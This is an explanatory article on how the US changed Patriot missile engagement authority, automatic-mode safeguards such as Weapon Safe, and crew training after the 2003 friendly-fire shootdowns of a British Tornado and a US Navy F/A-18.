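# Changes to Patriot rules of engagement, operating modes and crew training after 2003

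## How a Patriot battery decides to fire, and what the 2003 reviews found

The US Army bought Patriot, a mobile surface-to-air missile system, to shoot down aircraft and first fielded it in January 1984. Since the 1991 Gulf War, the Army has used it mainly against tactical ballistic missiles, which are short-range missiles that follow an arc to the ground after their rocket burns out. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The military calls such friendly fire fratricide.

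After the two losses, US forces changed who may order a Patriot shot, what the system may do without human approval, how its software distinguishes aircraft from missiles, and how crews train and qualify. The reports of the Army's board of inquiry and the full report of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, are classified. Outsiders know them from a published summary and from extracts that an Army researcher quoted.

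### Crew posts and command

A Patriot battery has a radar, a power plant, missile launchers, and the Engagement Control Station, a shelter on a five-ton truck where the crew works. The radar supplies the crew with tracks, each of which is the system's continuing record of one object. AFCENT, the US Air Force command for the Middle East, describes a crew of three, made up of a tactical control officer, a tactical control assistant and a communications specialist. The tactical control officer is responsible for identifying tracks and deciding whether to fire. Once the officer authorizes a shot, an enlisted soldier launches the missile, according to the US Army's *MOS 14E* (2019), a profile of that soldier's job.

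Patriot batteries are meant to fight together in a battalion, and *FM-44-15-1* (1987), an early Army manual on Patriot, gives six as the normal number. A tactical director directs their engagements from the battalion's command van, the Information and Coordination Central. A later Army doctrine manual, *FM 44-85 Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997), lists tactical directors and tactical control officers among its main readers.

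Above the battalion, command in Iraq was divided, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The land commander in Kuwait had operational command of the Army's air defence units, while an air operations centre in Saudi Arabia, under a US Air Force general, had tactical control of all air defence.

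### From radar detection to launch

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) breaks an engagement into four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience with Patriot, and much of what the public knows about Patriot crews comes from him.

The radar detects an object, and the software classifies it as an aircraft, a ballistic missile, or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions and so threatens the Patriot radar. Identification means determining whose it is. The main tool is IFF (identification friend or foe), which sends a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. Coalition aircraft in 2003 used the unencrypted Mode 1 and the encrypted Mode 4. If no reply comes, the crew can check the object's flight history or ask other units tracking the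 airspace, such as AWACS radar aircraft. The crew then applies the rules of engagement, and the battery fires or holds fire. An operator can still abort the missile in flight.

Classification and identification are separate judgments, but in 2003 they relied on some of the same evidence. According to the Ministry of Defence, the software counted a missing IFF reply among the signs of a hostile missile. An aircraft with a failed transponder therefore lost its best proof of being friendly and was also more likely to be classified as a missile.

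*Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of MIT course slides, allows about 20 seconds to detect a launch, 10 to 60 for the crew to verify and identify the track, and another 20 to choose a launcher and load data into the missile. An Iraqi Al Samoud missile flew for three to four minutes.

### Automatic and semi-automatic mode

In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery fires only after a person authorizes the shot, while in automatic mode it fires at any track that qualifies unless a person stops it. The screen may show the same information in both modes, but if the crew hesitates or misses something, the battery will hold fire in semi-automatic mode and fire in automatic mode.

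A systems engineer at Patriot's prime contractor told Hawley that the company had adapted Patriot's automatic logic from Safeguard, the first operational American anti-ballistic-missile system, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once a person gave approval, the computer mostly ran the battle. According to Hawley, Patriot got an automatic mode because the logic was available and because planners could imagine Cold War situations, such as a mass missile attack, that would overwhelm human operators.

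Automatic mode was poorly suited to the lower atmosphere, where Patriot operates among friendly aircraft and objects are easier to confuse. Safeguard's designers could assume that little else would be flying where it operated, and that a very high risk of error would be acceptable in a nuclear war. Hawley calls Patriot's algorithms "brittle", meaning that they cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. Automatic mode was also nearly all-or-nothing, because operators had few opportunities to steer an engagement other than by stopping it.

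The Army knew some of this at the start, and its 1984 guidance told units not to use automatic mode. From 1988, it upgraded Patriot to engage ballistic missiles, and those engagements are too quick and complex for a person to handle manually. Crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. The public saw the results as a triumph, and the Army became complacent after the war, according to Hawley. There were also anecdotal reports of near-fratricides in that war.

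The evidence on which operating modes Patriot batteries used in 2003 is uneven. The Defense Science Board (2005) described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic", and Hawley states that the batteries in the F/A-18 case were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. The British summary does not name the mode in the Tornado case, and it describes the crew as launching the missile. Bertuccelli, writing in 2004, said only that observers "believed" both shootdowns had happened in automatic mode.

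### The two shootdowns

Patriot's mission in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board's task force noted that it had no assigned role against aircraft, only a right to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. The task force counted up to 40 American fire units and 22 from four coalition nations, about 60 in all. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists 41 American batteries and 13 coalition ones, and neither document explains the difference. In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened areas that Patriot defended. Patriot engaged all nine, and the task force scored eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

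Adding the two fratricides gives 11 engagements by US units and an error rate of 18 per cent, which Hawley (2007) calls unacceptable in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. The same two errors amount to about one per 20,000 sorties. The task force reasoned that with so many aircraft passing so many radars, there were millions of chances for a mistake, so even a very rare fault could be expected to kill somebody. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, gives a higher rate of three incidents in 12 engagements. It also counts a US F-16 pilot's attack on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to him. Patriot did not fire in that case, so 18 per cent is the fairer measure of its own errors.

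The Tornado, ZG710, was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait late on 22 March 2003 (early on 23 March local time) when a Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The aircraft's flight profile met the software's criteria for such a weapon. The crew queried the aircraft by IFF and got no answer, most likely because a power failure had disabled the transponder without warning in the cockpit. The battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could contact its battalion only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The crew fired under the self-defence rules of engagement, and the missile killed both airmen.

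On 2 April, near Karbala in central Iraq, radar interference produced a false track that two batteries and their battalion's command van all took for an incoming ballistic missile. After the Tornado shootdown, units had begun keeping their launchers in standby, which prevented the system from firing by itself in automatic mode. The tactical director ordered the launchers to ready. According to Hawley, he only wanted to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order amounted to a command to fire. The interceptor, using its own seeker, found and hit Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18.

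The official version of that second loss differs from Hawley's on whether anyone decided to fire. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported a summary by US Central Command, which ran the war, according to which the command van ordered two missiles launched. The summary describes at length how the agreeing reports made operators at all three sites increasingly confident, but it does not explain how they came to see a missile at all. If Central Command is right, people made a wrong decision on bad data, whereas in Hawley's account nobody decided to fire, and the precaution taken after the Tornado failed because someone forgot, or had never known, what it would do in combination with automatic mode. Hawley wrote long afterwards, but he had discussed the case with the officer who led the Army's inquiry, and his account explains more.

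The sources also disagree about how long the Patriot crew had to decide whether to fire on the Tornado. The British board put it at about one minute, while Hawley's 2007 report for the Army Research Laboratory gives less than ten seconds. Both had good access to evidence. The British had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries, and the laboratory's staff read documents from the inquiries. Neither source gives the starting point for its figure. One may count from the track's first appearance and the other from the moment it qualified as a threat, but that is a guess. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, an advocacy group, writes that the crew saw an object due to hit their radar "within seconds", which is closer to the shorter figure. The difference matters for every later reform that relies on human consent, because a crew with a minute can check a track's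 history or call the neighbouring battery, while a crew with ten seconds can do little more than accept what the screen shows. The British board thought that delay alone would probably have saved the aircraft, because its flight path was about to change and the software would then have reclassified it.

### What the reviews asked for

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reported Central Command's finding that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, killing two allies, had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. The investigators found no negligence. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it faulted the rules themselves, the equipment and the training. It judged the rules of engagement "not robust enough" to keep a crew from classifying a friendly aircraft as a missile and then shooting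 it in self-defence.

The reviews identified different equipment problems. The Defense Science Board wanted Mode 4 fixed because it had "performed very poorly", and was puzzled that nobody had repaired a fault so familiar from training exercises. It also wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon director of operational testing, similarly said in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) that joint tests had revealed communications problems in telling friend from foe as far back as the early 1990s. The British board concentrated on the classification criteria, which programmers had based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world. It thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

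Either repair might well have saved the Tornado. The British board was certain about the first, finding that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. It is not clear that either repair would have saved the F/A-18, because if Hawley is right that the track was false, it did not correspond to an aircraft that could have answered a query.

The Defense Science Board task force also found that Patriot, AWACS and the Navy's Aegis ships lacked the links and architecture to share data and match their tracks, although planners had assumed they did so, and that a battery could be "very much alone". The British board listed autonomous operation as a contributory factor and thought that a crew with a wider picture would probably have recognized the Tornado as friendly. McCarthy (2013) explains in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*,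 an MIT thesis on the accident, that without a data link or Mode 1 codes, the battery had only one means of identification, which failed. By December 2004 the Army was fitting satellite radio to battalion command vans.

Connecting batteries is a limited remedy, though. In the F/A-18 case, the batteries shared their conclusions, which spread the mistake, and they lacked a source of information independent of the Patriot radars.

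The task force's broadest criticism was of Patriot's operating philosophy. The Army had designed the system and trained its operators for heavy missile attacks, in which trusting the software makes sense. But in Iraq there were about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The task force asked for "more operator involvement and control", and for changes to software, displays and training to make that possible. In extracts from the full report quoted by Hawley, it called for a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy and for exercises with "unbriefed surprises".

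The reviews criticised crew training. An Army information paper, *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (September 2003), conceded that training and interoperability problems may have contributed to the losses. The British board reported that the Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that the crew that shot down the Tornado had been taught about generic threats, with little on Iraq's own weapons or on spotting false alarms. It still called the crew "fully trained". The crew had met the Army's standard, but the Army's board of inquiry found that standard too low. Its reports, as Hawley quotes them, describe crews "trained to such a limited standard" that the Army should not have trusted them with such a lethal weapon, and training that favoured "rote drills" over judgment. The board asked the Army to re-examine the expertise the job requires.

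The Army Research Laboratory was the last to investigate, and it examined how the situation had arisen. Major General Michael Vane, the commander of Fort Bliss, home of the air defence school, wanted to know how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading inquiry documents, conducting interviews and observing crews, and briefed Vane that October. They traced the trouble to Patriot's design. Engineers had automated whatever they could and left operators to catch the system's errors, without checking whether people could do that. Operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but the crews' training never included warnings about it.

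The crews in the vans then showed automation bias, which Hawley defines as unwarranted over-reliance on automation. People who watch a system that is nearly always right stop monitoring it closely, and they tend to accept its recommendations without weighing the evidence. Hawley did not blame the particular soldiers, who did what the Army had taught and rewarded. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, supports him. It compares Patriot with Aegis and finds that two services can use similar technology in different ways, and that their choices of doctrine, training and certification can create the bias.

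The laboratory first recommended effective human supervisory control, meaning that soldiers, not the software, make the final decision to fire. Hawley wrote in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that this requires a crew to have the technical means to know what is going on around it and enough expertise to understand what it sees. Pressing a button because the screen recommends it does not meet these conditions. The second recommendation was to raise crews' expertise, a word Hawley deliberately used instead of "training". To him, expertise means being able to think through a confusing situation, and it takes years in the job and coaching from people who are already good at it.

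*Machine Failing* argues that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to override the system. It places the real fault in how the Army and its contractor Raytheon developed the software, with soldiers trying it only when the design was nearly fixed. The argument about operators is hard to rebut if the ten-second figure for the Tornado is right, but much less persuasive if the one-minute figure is. Hawley makes the same criticism of the development process but still wanted the crews improved.

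The agreement among the American reviews is also less independent than it appears. Hawley, who led the laboratory's study and quotes the passages that support its findings, is the main public source for the Army board's views on training and for the fuller wording of the Defense Science Board's advice. The British board, however, used its own evidence and reached similar conclusions about training and trust in the system.

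The published British recommendations include no changes to Patriot, which belonged to the US Army. They cover the Tornado's IFF equipment, airspace planning and sharing findings with the Americans. British liaison officers at Central Command were also to follow up on what the US did next. The US Army had to reconcile two demands from the Defense Science Board, which wanted it to give operators more control and to prepare for wars harder than Iraq, in which Patriot would have to fight missiles and aircraft at the same time.

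## Limits on who may order a shot, from March 2003 onward

Commanders made the first change within days of losing the Tornado, telling batteries to keep their launchers in standby, a setting Patriot already had.

### Launchers in standby

In automatic mode, a battery fires once a track qualifies as a threat and a launcher is in ready status. With the launchers on standby, the software could still track and evaluate objects at the speed that ballistic missile defence requires, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Hawley believes commanders wanted a "second look" before each engagement.

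Under this arrangement, readying a launcher was the only human act between a qualifying track and a launch. People could easily misunderstand that act, because it sounds like preparation that lets a later order to fire take effect quickly, and in automatic mode there was no later order.

According to Hawley, the safeguard failed on 2 April. The false track had already been classified as a ballistic missile, and only the standby setting kept the batteries from firing. When the tactical director ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare, the first available launcher fired.

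The safeguard depended on one officer keeping track of the settings on equipment in other vans when he was busiest. He had either forgotten the automatic setting or never known of it.

The crew could still have aborted the interceptor in flight. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that the tactical director had enough evidence to do so and recommended that he receive a formal reprimand from a general officer. Hawley considers the recommendation unwarranted and an example of hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He doubts that they knew for certain they had engaged an F/A-18.

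Central Command's version, in which the command van ordered the launch, leads to a different criticism of standby. In that version, people did take a second look, but they saw the same false track. A pause helps only if someone uses it to check a source other than the Patriot radars.

Hawley's two accounts of the standby practice do not quite match. In 2017 he wrote that commanders introduced it after the Tornado loss. In his 2011 Armed Forces Journal article he wrote that it became standard in "some Patriot units" after "the OIF fratricides", in the plural, and that crews wanted the second look. (OIF is Operation Iraqi Freedom, the American name for the invasion.) If the practice began only after both losses, it cannot have contributed to the second. The 2017 account is probably right about when it began, because it is more detailed and includes standby in its explanation of the F/A-18 loss.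 Both accounts could be true if some units adopted standby in late March and it became routine later. The Army eventually replaced the practice with Weapon Safe, a control that requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement.

### The Air Force withdraws Patriot's authority

After the second loss, according to Hawley, who is the public source for the order, the Air Force allowed Patriot units to fire only when its controlling authority specifically approved the shot. The order also covered self-defence. It had to, because a rule that exempted self-defence would still have permitted the shot at the Tornado.

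The cause of Patriot's failures was still unknown in early April. Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, director of the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency, told a Senate panel on 9 April that it might be both human and mechanical error and that investigations were under way, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. The military could change who was allowed to order a shot without knowing the cause. Philip Coyle, the former Pentagon testing director, argued in the same article for "much more restrictive rules of engagement" if Patriot could not tell a missile from an aeroplane. Joseph Cirincione, who had led a congressional assessment of Patriot after the 1991 war, went further, saying the military should have stood the system down until it knew why Patriot was shooting at friendly aircraft.

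The restriction had almost no drawback against aircraft. The Los Angeles Times reported that Iraq flew no aircraft during the war, so any aircraft on a Patriot screen was almost certainly friendly. An air controller could also check flight schedules, radio the pilots or consult radars in other places. The British board's view of the Tornado case suggests that the wait for an answer also protected friendly aircraft.

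Ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for that wait. The crew's own steps already took up a good part of an Al Samoud's short flight, and the interceptor needed time to reach the missile. Under the new rule, a request to the Air Force and a reply also had to fit into that flight time. Hawley concludes that, in practice, the order "took Patriot out of the fight".

Patriot did not fire again in that campaign. Iraq, "luckily" in Hawley's word, had no more ballistic missiles for it to shoot at. The restriction was therefore never tested against a ballistic missile attack, the case for which it was least suited. With no further shots fired, the absence of further friendly losses is weak evidence in its favour.

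### Who holds engagement authority in current doctrine

A theatre's rules of engagement are not public, but the US services publish the doctrine from which commanders write them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's first revision of their doctrine on air and missile threats after the shootdowns came in 2007 and added "significant discussion" of identification, commitment and engagement. It is unclear whether they added this because of Patriot. The fullest public statement of the rules is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), but its details may have changed since, because a new edition replaced it on 6 April 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*. The Air Force issued its own current publication, *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-01*, in June 2023.

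The 2017 doctrine separates three powers. Identification authority is the power to label a track friendly, hostile or something else. Commit authority is the power to tell a unit to prepare, for example by tracking and targeting an object. Engagement authority is the power to decide to fire. A commander with commit authority does not automatically have engagement authority, and an officer with both must still make the two decisions separately. The standby practice of 2003 had removed the distinction between committing and engaging, because in automatic mode a single order did both.

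The joint force commander, who runs the whole operation, holds engagement authority and normally delegates it to an area air defence commander, usually the senior air commander. The area air defence commander may pass it down to the commanders of regions and sectors. The Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps provide those commanders. The Army owns the Patriots but does not need to be able to run a region or sector.

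The level of command that can order a shot may differ by type of target. In an example from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, individual surface-to-air missile units hold authority over ballistic missiles, while authority over enemy aircraft normally stays with the sector commander or higher. The Joint Chiefs advise delegating authority over ballistic missiles to "the lowest practical level" because there is so little time.

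Doctrine also distinguishes three modes of control, which determine how a battery and its superiors share the work:

- Under centralized control, the battery must ask permission for each engagement. This is the normal arrangement for aircraft, and its purpose is to reduce the risk of hitting friendly ones.
- Under decentralized control, the higher unit watches and intervenes only when necessary, for example to protect a friendly aircraft or to stop two batteries firing at the same target.
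- A battery operates autonomously when it has lost voice, data and text contact with its headquarters. Its commander then takes full responsibility for firing, within the rules and orders already in force.

Crews have the most freedom in the third mode, when they also have the least information. The battery that shot down the Tornado was close to that situation because it had only one relayed radio link.

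Hawley wrote in January 2017 that the Air Force still held engagement authority for any Patriot shot. Public doctrine broadly supports him on aircraft, except that a Navy or Marine officer may command the sector. It mostly does not support him on ballistic missiles, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff published an example just three months later in which missile units held that authority.

One passage of U.S. Air Force doctrine recommends delegating air defence authorities to the lowest practical level, in nearly the same words as the Joint Chiefs. But the Air Force's *Counterair Operations*, in a section dated September 2019, says that where identification is difficult, a control and reporting centre may be the lowest level with authority over both air and missile threats. Such a centre is a ground radar post that directs fighters and missile units in its sector. An Air Force commander could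 therefore have kept authority over every Patriot shot without departing from doctrine. Hawley may also have meant that the authority belongs to an Air Force commander even when he delegates it. His statement was most likely right about aircraft but too broad about ballistic missiles, though only the orders in force at the time could confirm this.

The 2003 losses show a weakness in having separate rules for aircraft and missiles. Neither plane that was shot down appeared as an aircraft on the Patriot screens, so a rule that reserves decisions about aircraft for a sector commander would not have applied to either shot. The Air Force's order of April 2003 would have covered both, because it made no exception for missiles or for self-defence. Doctrine returns authority over missiles to the firing units, which restores Patriot's usefulness but makes safety depend more on correct classification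 and on what the crew does before consenting to fire.

### Weapons control status, hostile criteria and self-defence

Engagement authority settles who decides. A separate instruction, the weapons control status, sets how sure they must be. US forces use three:

- Under weapons free, a unit may fire at anything that nobody has positively identified as friendly.
- Under weapons tight, the normal status, it may fire only at targets that meet the criteria for hostile.
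- Under weapons hold, it may fire only in self-defence or on an order from proper higher authority.

An aircraft with a dead transponder is in most danger under weapons free, because crews cannot easily identify it as friendly. The Air Force's 2003 order was stricter than weapons hold, which still permits self-defence.

The area air defence commander sets the weapons control status and may set one for ballistic missiles and another for anything with wings or rotors. The status can also vary by weapon and by part of the sky. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, US forces generally announce changes by voice and text chat, not over the data link that carries tracks. A battery with poor communications could therefore miss a change.

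The joint force commander approves the criteria for calling a track hostile, and staff officers turn them into a decision tree. The best evidence is positive identification, such as a coded transponder reply, a visual sighting or a radar contact that matches an authenticated radio report. Without it, units may use procedural identification, checking whether an aircraft keeps to the agreed routes, heights and times. If it breaks those rules and nobody can positively identify it, units may assume it is hostile.

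A damaged friendly aircraft can fail both tests because it may have lost its transponder and need to take the shortest way home. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want every airspace plan to include procedures for recovering aircraft that cannot identify themselves. They also warn that letting Patriot identify tracks automatically can cause mistaken identification and friendly fire, although it reduces the workload in a crowded sky.

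The right of self-defence complicates these controls. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine, unit commanders "always retain" the right and obligation to defend their units against a hostile act or a demonstrated intent to commit one. Read literally, the doctrine rules out an order like the one Hawley describes from 2003, and no public document explains how the Air Force reconciled the two. One guess is that the order withdrew only the standing permission to treat an apparent anti-radiation missile as an attack.

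A note in the same doctrine is even more relevant to the Tornado case. When the status is free or tight, any unit that a missile directly threatens may normally engage it, whether the missile is "friend or foe". This is sensible if the object is a missile, but it would also let a crew fire if its screen wrongly showed an anti-radiation missile diving at its radar.

Commanders do not publish the area air defence plan or the special instructions that accompany the daily orders for air operations, so outsiders cannot see the criteria that a crew actually applies. The main manual on how the services combine their air defences, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air and Missile Defense* (2023), has appendices on the military's classified SIPR network. The rules for allied Patriot crews are also uncertain, because their governments may attach national conditions to a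 coalition's rules.

### The Army's fire control officer

When a sector commander decides whether Patriot may shoot at an aircraft, an air defence artillery fire control officer connects that commander with the batteries. This Army officer works among the air controllers of another service. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require one in every air defence area, region or sector that uses Army missile units, and note that the Air Force relies on the Army for expertise in surface-to-air missiles.

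The U.S. Army's *Air Defense Artillery Brigade Techniques* (2016) describes the post in detail. The brigade fills it with experienced senior tactical control officers and battalion tactical directors, who have worked in the vans the post communicates with. They may sit in an Air Force control and reporting centre, a Marine air operations centre, an AWACS aircraft or an Aegis ship. They use the host's console and work under the host's senior weapons director or mission crew commander. The element must be able to operate around the clock.

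Much of the fire control officer's work is matching tracks. A Patriot battery and an air control centre may track the same aircraft under different labels, or one may have identified it as friendly while the other lists it as unknown. The officer compares the two pictures, passes identifications in both directions and relays orders to engage or hold fire. A dedicated, secure voice circuit, the engagement control net, links the officer with the battalion and its batteries.

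Together, the manuals imply this sequence for a shot at an aircraft. The battery or battalion reports a suspicious track to the fire control officer, who checks it against the control centre's picture. Whoever holds engagement authority decides whether to fire, and the fire control officer sends the order back down. If the target is a ballistic missile and the battery already holds authority, it can report the engagement over the same circuit without delaying it.

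In the Tornado case, such a check could have given the Patriot crew a second view of the same airspace, which they lacked. It would have worked only if the crew could make contact and the track lasted long enough for somebody to compare it with other sensor data. The check might also have helped in the F/A-18 case, since a controller with independent radars could have noticed that no other sensor had detected a missile.

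It is uncertain how far the fire control officer's post grew out of the 2003 losses. Hawley writes that after the shootdowns the Army added oversight to Patriot's "kill chain", the line of people and equipment involved in an engagement decision, but he does not mention this officer. The U.S. Army (2020), in its general manual on air and missile defence, concedes that its command systems lack commonality and have separate interfaces. The fire control officer is one of the people who must therefore make sense of what the manual calls "sometimes conflicting or ambiguous information".

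### How tightly to hold authority

The main argument for keeping authority high is that a sector commander sees more of the sky than a battery does and knows more about friendly flights. Many aircraft that look suspicious on one radar will look ordinary at the control centre, and a crew that has to ask permission will learn this before firing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff add a political reason: a senior commander may keep the decision so that a junior unit does not escalate a conflict by accident. These arguments are very strong where the enemy flies little and many friendly aircraft are in the air, as in Iraq in 2003.

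Limits on who may order a shot become harder to maintain as an attack grows. A large raid can produce more tracks than one headquarters can judge, and jamming or a direct hit can cut the communications link needed to get permission. The U.S. Army's 2020 manual, written for war against well-equipped opponents, states that commanders "must" delegate authorization to engage to the lowest level possible. Similarly, according to U.S. Air Force doctrine, rules that require constant approval from above can teach airmen to hesitate when they should act and can put friendly forces at unnecessary risk.

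Cruise missiles are the hardest case for a rule that depends on the type of target, because they have wings and engines like aircraft and can arrive among aircraft. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that the rules should normally let units engage cruise missiles as soon as they detect them, whereas engaging aircraft normally requires permission. A crew facing a fast, low track without a transponder reply may not know which rule applies. The Joint Chiefs also accept that in a mass attack by aircraft and cruise missiles, a commander may have to act on weaker identification, and risk more friendly fire, to keep even one attacker from getting through. This applies especially when the attackers might carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

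Under the Joint Chiefs' compromise, a headquarters should keep engagement authority as long as it can manage the battle adequately, and the area air defence commander must specify when others may take over. This fits the evidence from 2003 better than a permanent ban or general delegation. But it requires commanders to recognize in time that they are losing control of the battle, and to have told their batteries beforehand what to do if that happens.

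Delegating the authority to fire also requires batteries that can use it well. The U.S. Army tells commanders to base how much they delegate partly on their confidence in their subordinates. In 2003 the Army's board of inquiry found that Patriot crews had not earned that confidence, and by Hawley's account in 2017 the Army had still not corrected many of the deficiencies in their training and experience. A commander who doubts the crews has good reason to keep the decision, but he may not have time to make it when a ballistic missile is incoming.

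## Operator consent before launch

A Patriot battery in automatic mode can fire without anyone giving an order, so the Army changed the equipment as well as limiting engagement authority. It added Weapon Safe, which prevents a launch until an operator consents, and tried out a larger command post that would have taken the firing decision away from the crew in the battery van.

### Weapon Safe

Public knowledge of Weapon Safe comes from one paragraph of Hawley's 2011 article in the Armed Forces Journal. He gives no date for the change, but his laboratory helped introduce it during the five years of work with the Army that followed the October 2004 briefing.

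According to Hawley, Weapon Safe had the same operational effect as putting launchers in standby, "but without the downside". He does not specify the downside, but it was probably the flaw that appeared on 2 April 2003, when an order meant only to prepare the launchers caused one to fire. The standby practice used one setting for both a launcher's readiness and permission to fire. Weapon Safe separates the two, so a crew can presumably keep its launchers ready while it examines a track. An operator also consents to engaging a particular track, whereas a launcher returned to ready in automatic mode would fire at whatever the software had classified as a threat.

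Hawley calls the Weapon Safe control "a step back" from fully automated engagement. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces a ten-level scale of automation devised by Thomas Sheridan, who originated the idea of supervisory control. The scale runs from level 1, where the computer offers no help, to level 10, where it acts alone and ignores the operator. At level 6, which is roughly how Patriot's automatic mode works, the computer gives the operator a limited time to veto an action before carrying it out. At level 5 it acts only if the operator approves. Weapon Safe moves a battery from level 6 to level 5, so the battery no longer launches if the crew does nothing.

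With Weapon Safe on, the computer apparently still performs most of the engagement tasks. It prepares the engagement, and the crew decides whether to fire. This is closer to what Sheridan calls sharing control, in which the computer and a person control different parts of a task at the same time, than to trading control, in which the computer takes over from the person. Hawley and colleagues describe a crew's switch from semi-automatic to automatic mode against a ballistic missile as trading control to the computer.

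Hawley's team thought Patriot's difficulties came more from the lack of a well-defined system of people, posts and procedures for running an air battle than from individual pieces of equipment, so they did not think a new control could solve the problem by itself. They were also mildly surprised by how much retraining the equipment changes required. Each change altered how crews used the system, so crews had to learn new procedures.

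### One false track under four settings

The false track of 2 April helps show what each setting does. Radar interference creates the track, and the software classifies it as a ballistic missile that threatens a defended area. The operating mode affects neither step. The screen shows an incoming missile before the crew has done anything.

The settings differ in what happens next. Hawley describes the two operating modes and the standby practice. For Weapon Safe, he states only that operators must explicitly consent, so the table's description of what the computer does in that setting is an inference.

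| Setting | What the system does | What a person must do | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, launchers ready | Fires at the track | Recognize the error and stop the engagement, or abort the interceptor in flight | The battery fires at a missile that does not exist |
| Automatic, launchers in standby | Tracks and evaluates the object but cannot fire | Keep the launchers in standby, because returning one to ready causes a launch | No launch |
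| Automatic, Weapon Safe on | Prepares the engagement and holds fire, even with launchers ready | Give or withhold consent for this track | No launch |
| Semi-automatic | Supports the crew with information and holds fire | Handle more of the engagement and decide whether to authorize the shot | No launch |

Once an interceptor is in the air, the danger is the same under all four settings. Its seeker may find a friendly aircraft, as one did on 2 April, and the crew can abort only if it realizes its mistake during the few seconds of flight.

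Weapon Safe might have saved the F/A-18, depending on which account of the loss is right. If the tactical director wanted only to prepare for a launch, as Hawley believes, his order would not have fired a missile until he took a second, deliberate step. If the command van ordered the launch, as Central Command reported, the crews would probably have consented, because those in all three vans thought the track was a missile. Weapon Safe might not have saved the Tornado either, since the British summary says the Patriot crew launched the missile.

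If the incoming missile is real, however, a battery in automatic mode still fires when its crew is inattentive, while under the other three settings the missile gets through. Weapon Safe therefore protects friendly aircraft from a crew's inattention but puts the people and equipment that the battery is defending at greater risk. Semi-automatic mode carries the same risk and gives the crew more to do in the time available.

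A crew also has to know which setting the system is in. For *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (2019), an Army-sponsored study, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators and asked them to rank eight problems by potential harm to a mission. Losing track of the system's mode came fifth. Some soldiers dismissed it because training covered it, while others ranked it higher because it could lead to system damage or fratricide. Operators may adjust a setting and fail to return to the correct mode. Weapon Safe gives them one more setting to remember, and they may fire late if they forget it is on or shoot down a friendly aircraft if they wrongly believe it is on.

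### The Fire Coordination Center

Weapon Safe lets a crew withhold a shot but gives it no better information for deciding whether to fire. Hoping to provide that information, the Army added the Fire Coordination Center to a Patriot battalion's command post for an operational test in 2006. Hawley, whose team evaluated human performance in the test, compares it to the combat information center of a Navy Aegis cruiser, where the crew combines radar tracks with other reports and directs the ship's weapons.

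If the concept had worked, the center would have replaced the battery and battalion vans as the "trigger-puller" for Patriot units. According to Hawley, the air defence branch was implicitly recognizing that it could no longer leave engagements to "two people inside a van", the tactical control officer and the tactical control assistant.

According to Hawley, the center had to give its staff the additional awareness to make more accurate decisions, and had to do so in time. Meeting both conditions is hard because more people and more sources of information can produce a better picture, but people need time to compare reports and agree on what they mean. Whether the Tornado crew had ten seconds or a minute, a battalion post could have helped only through a quick and reliable link, which that battery did not have.

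Moving the decision to battalion level would not have been enough in the F/A-18 case without information from sensors other than the Patriot radars.

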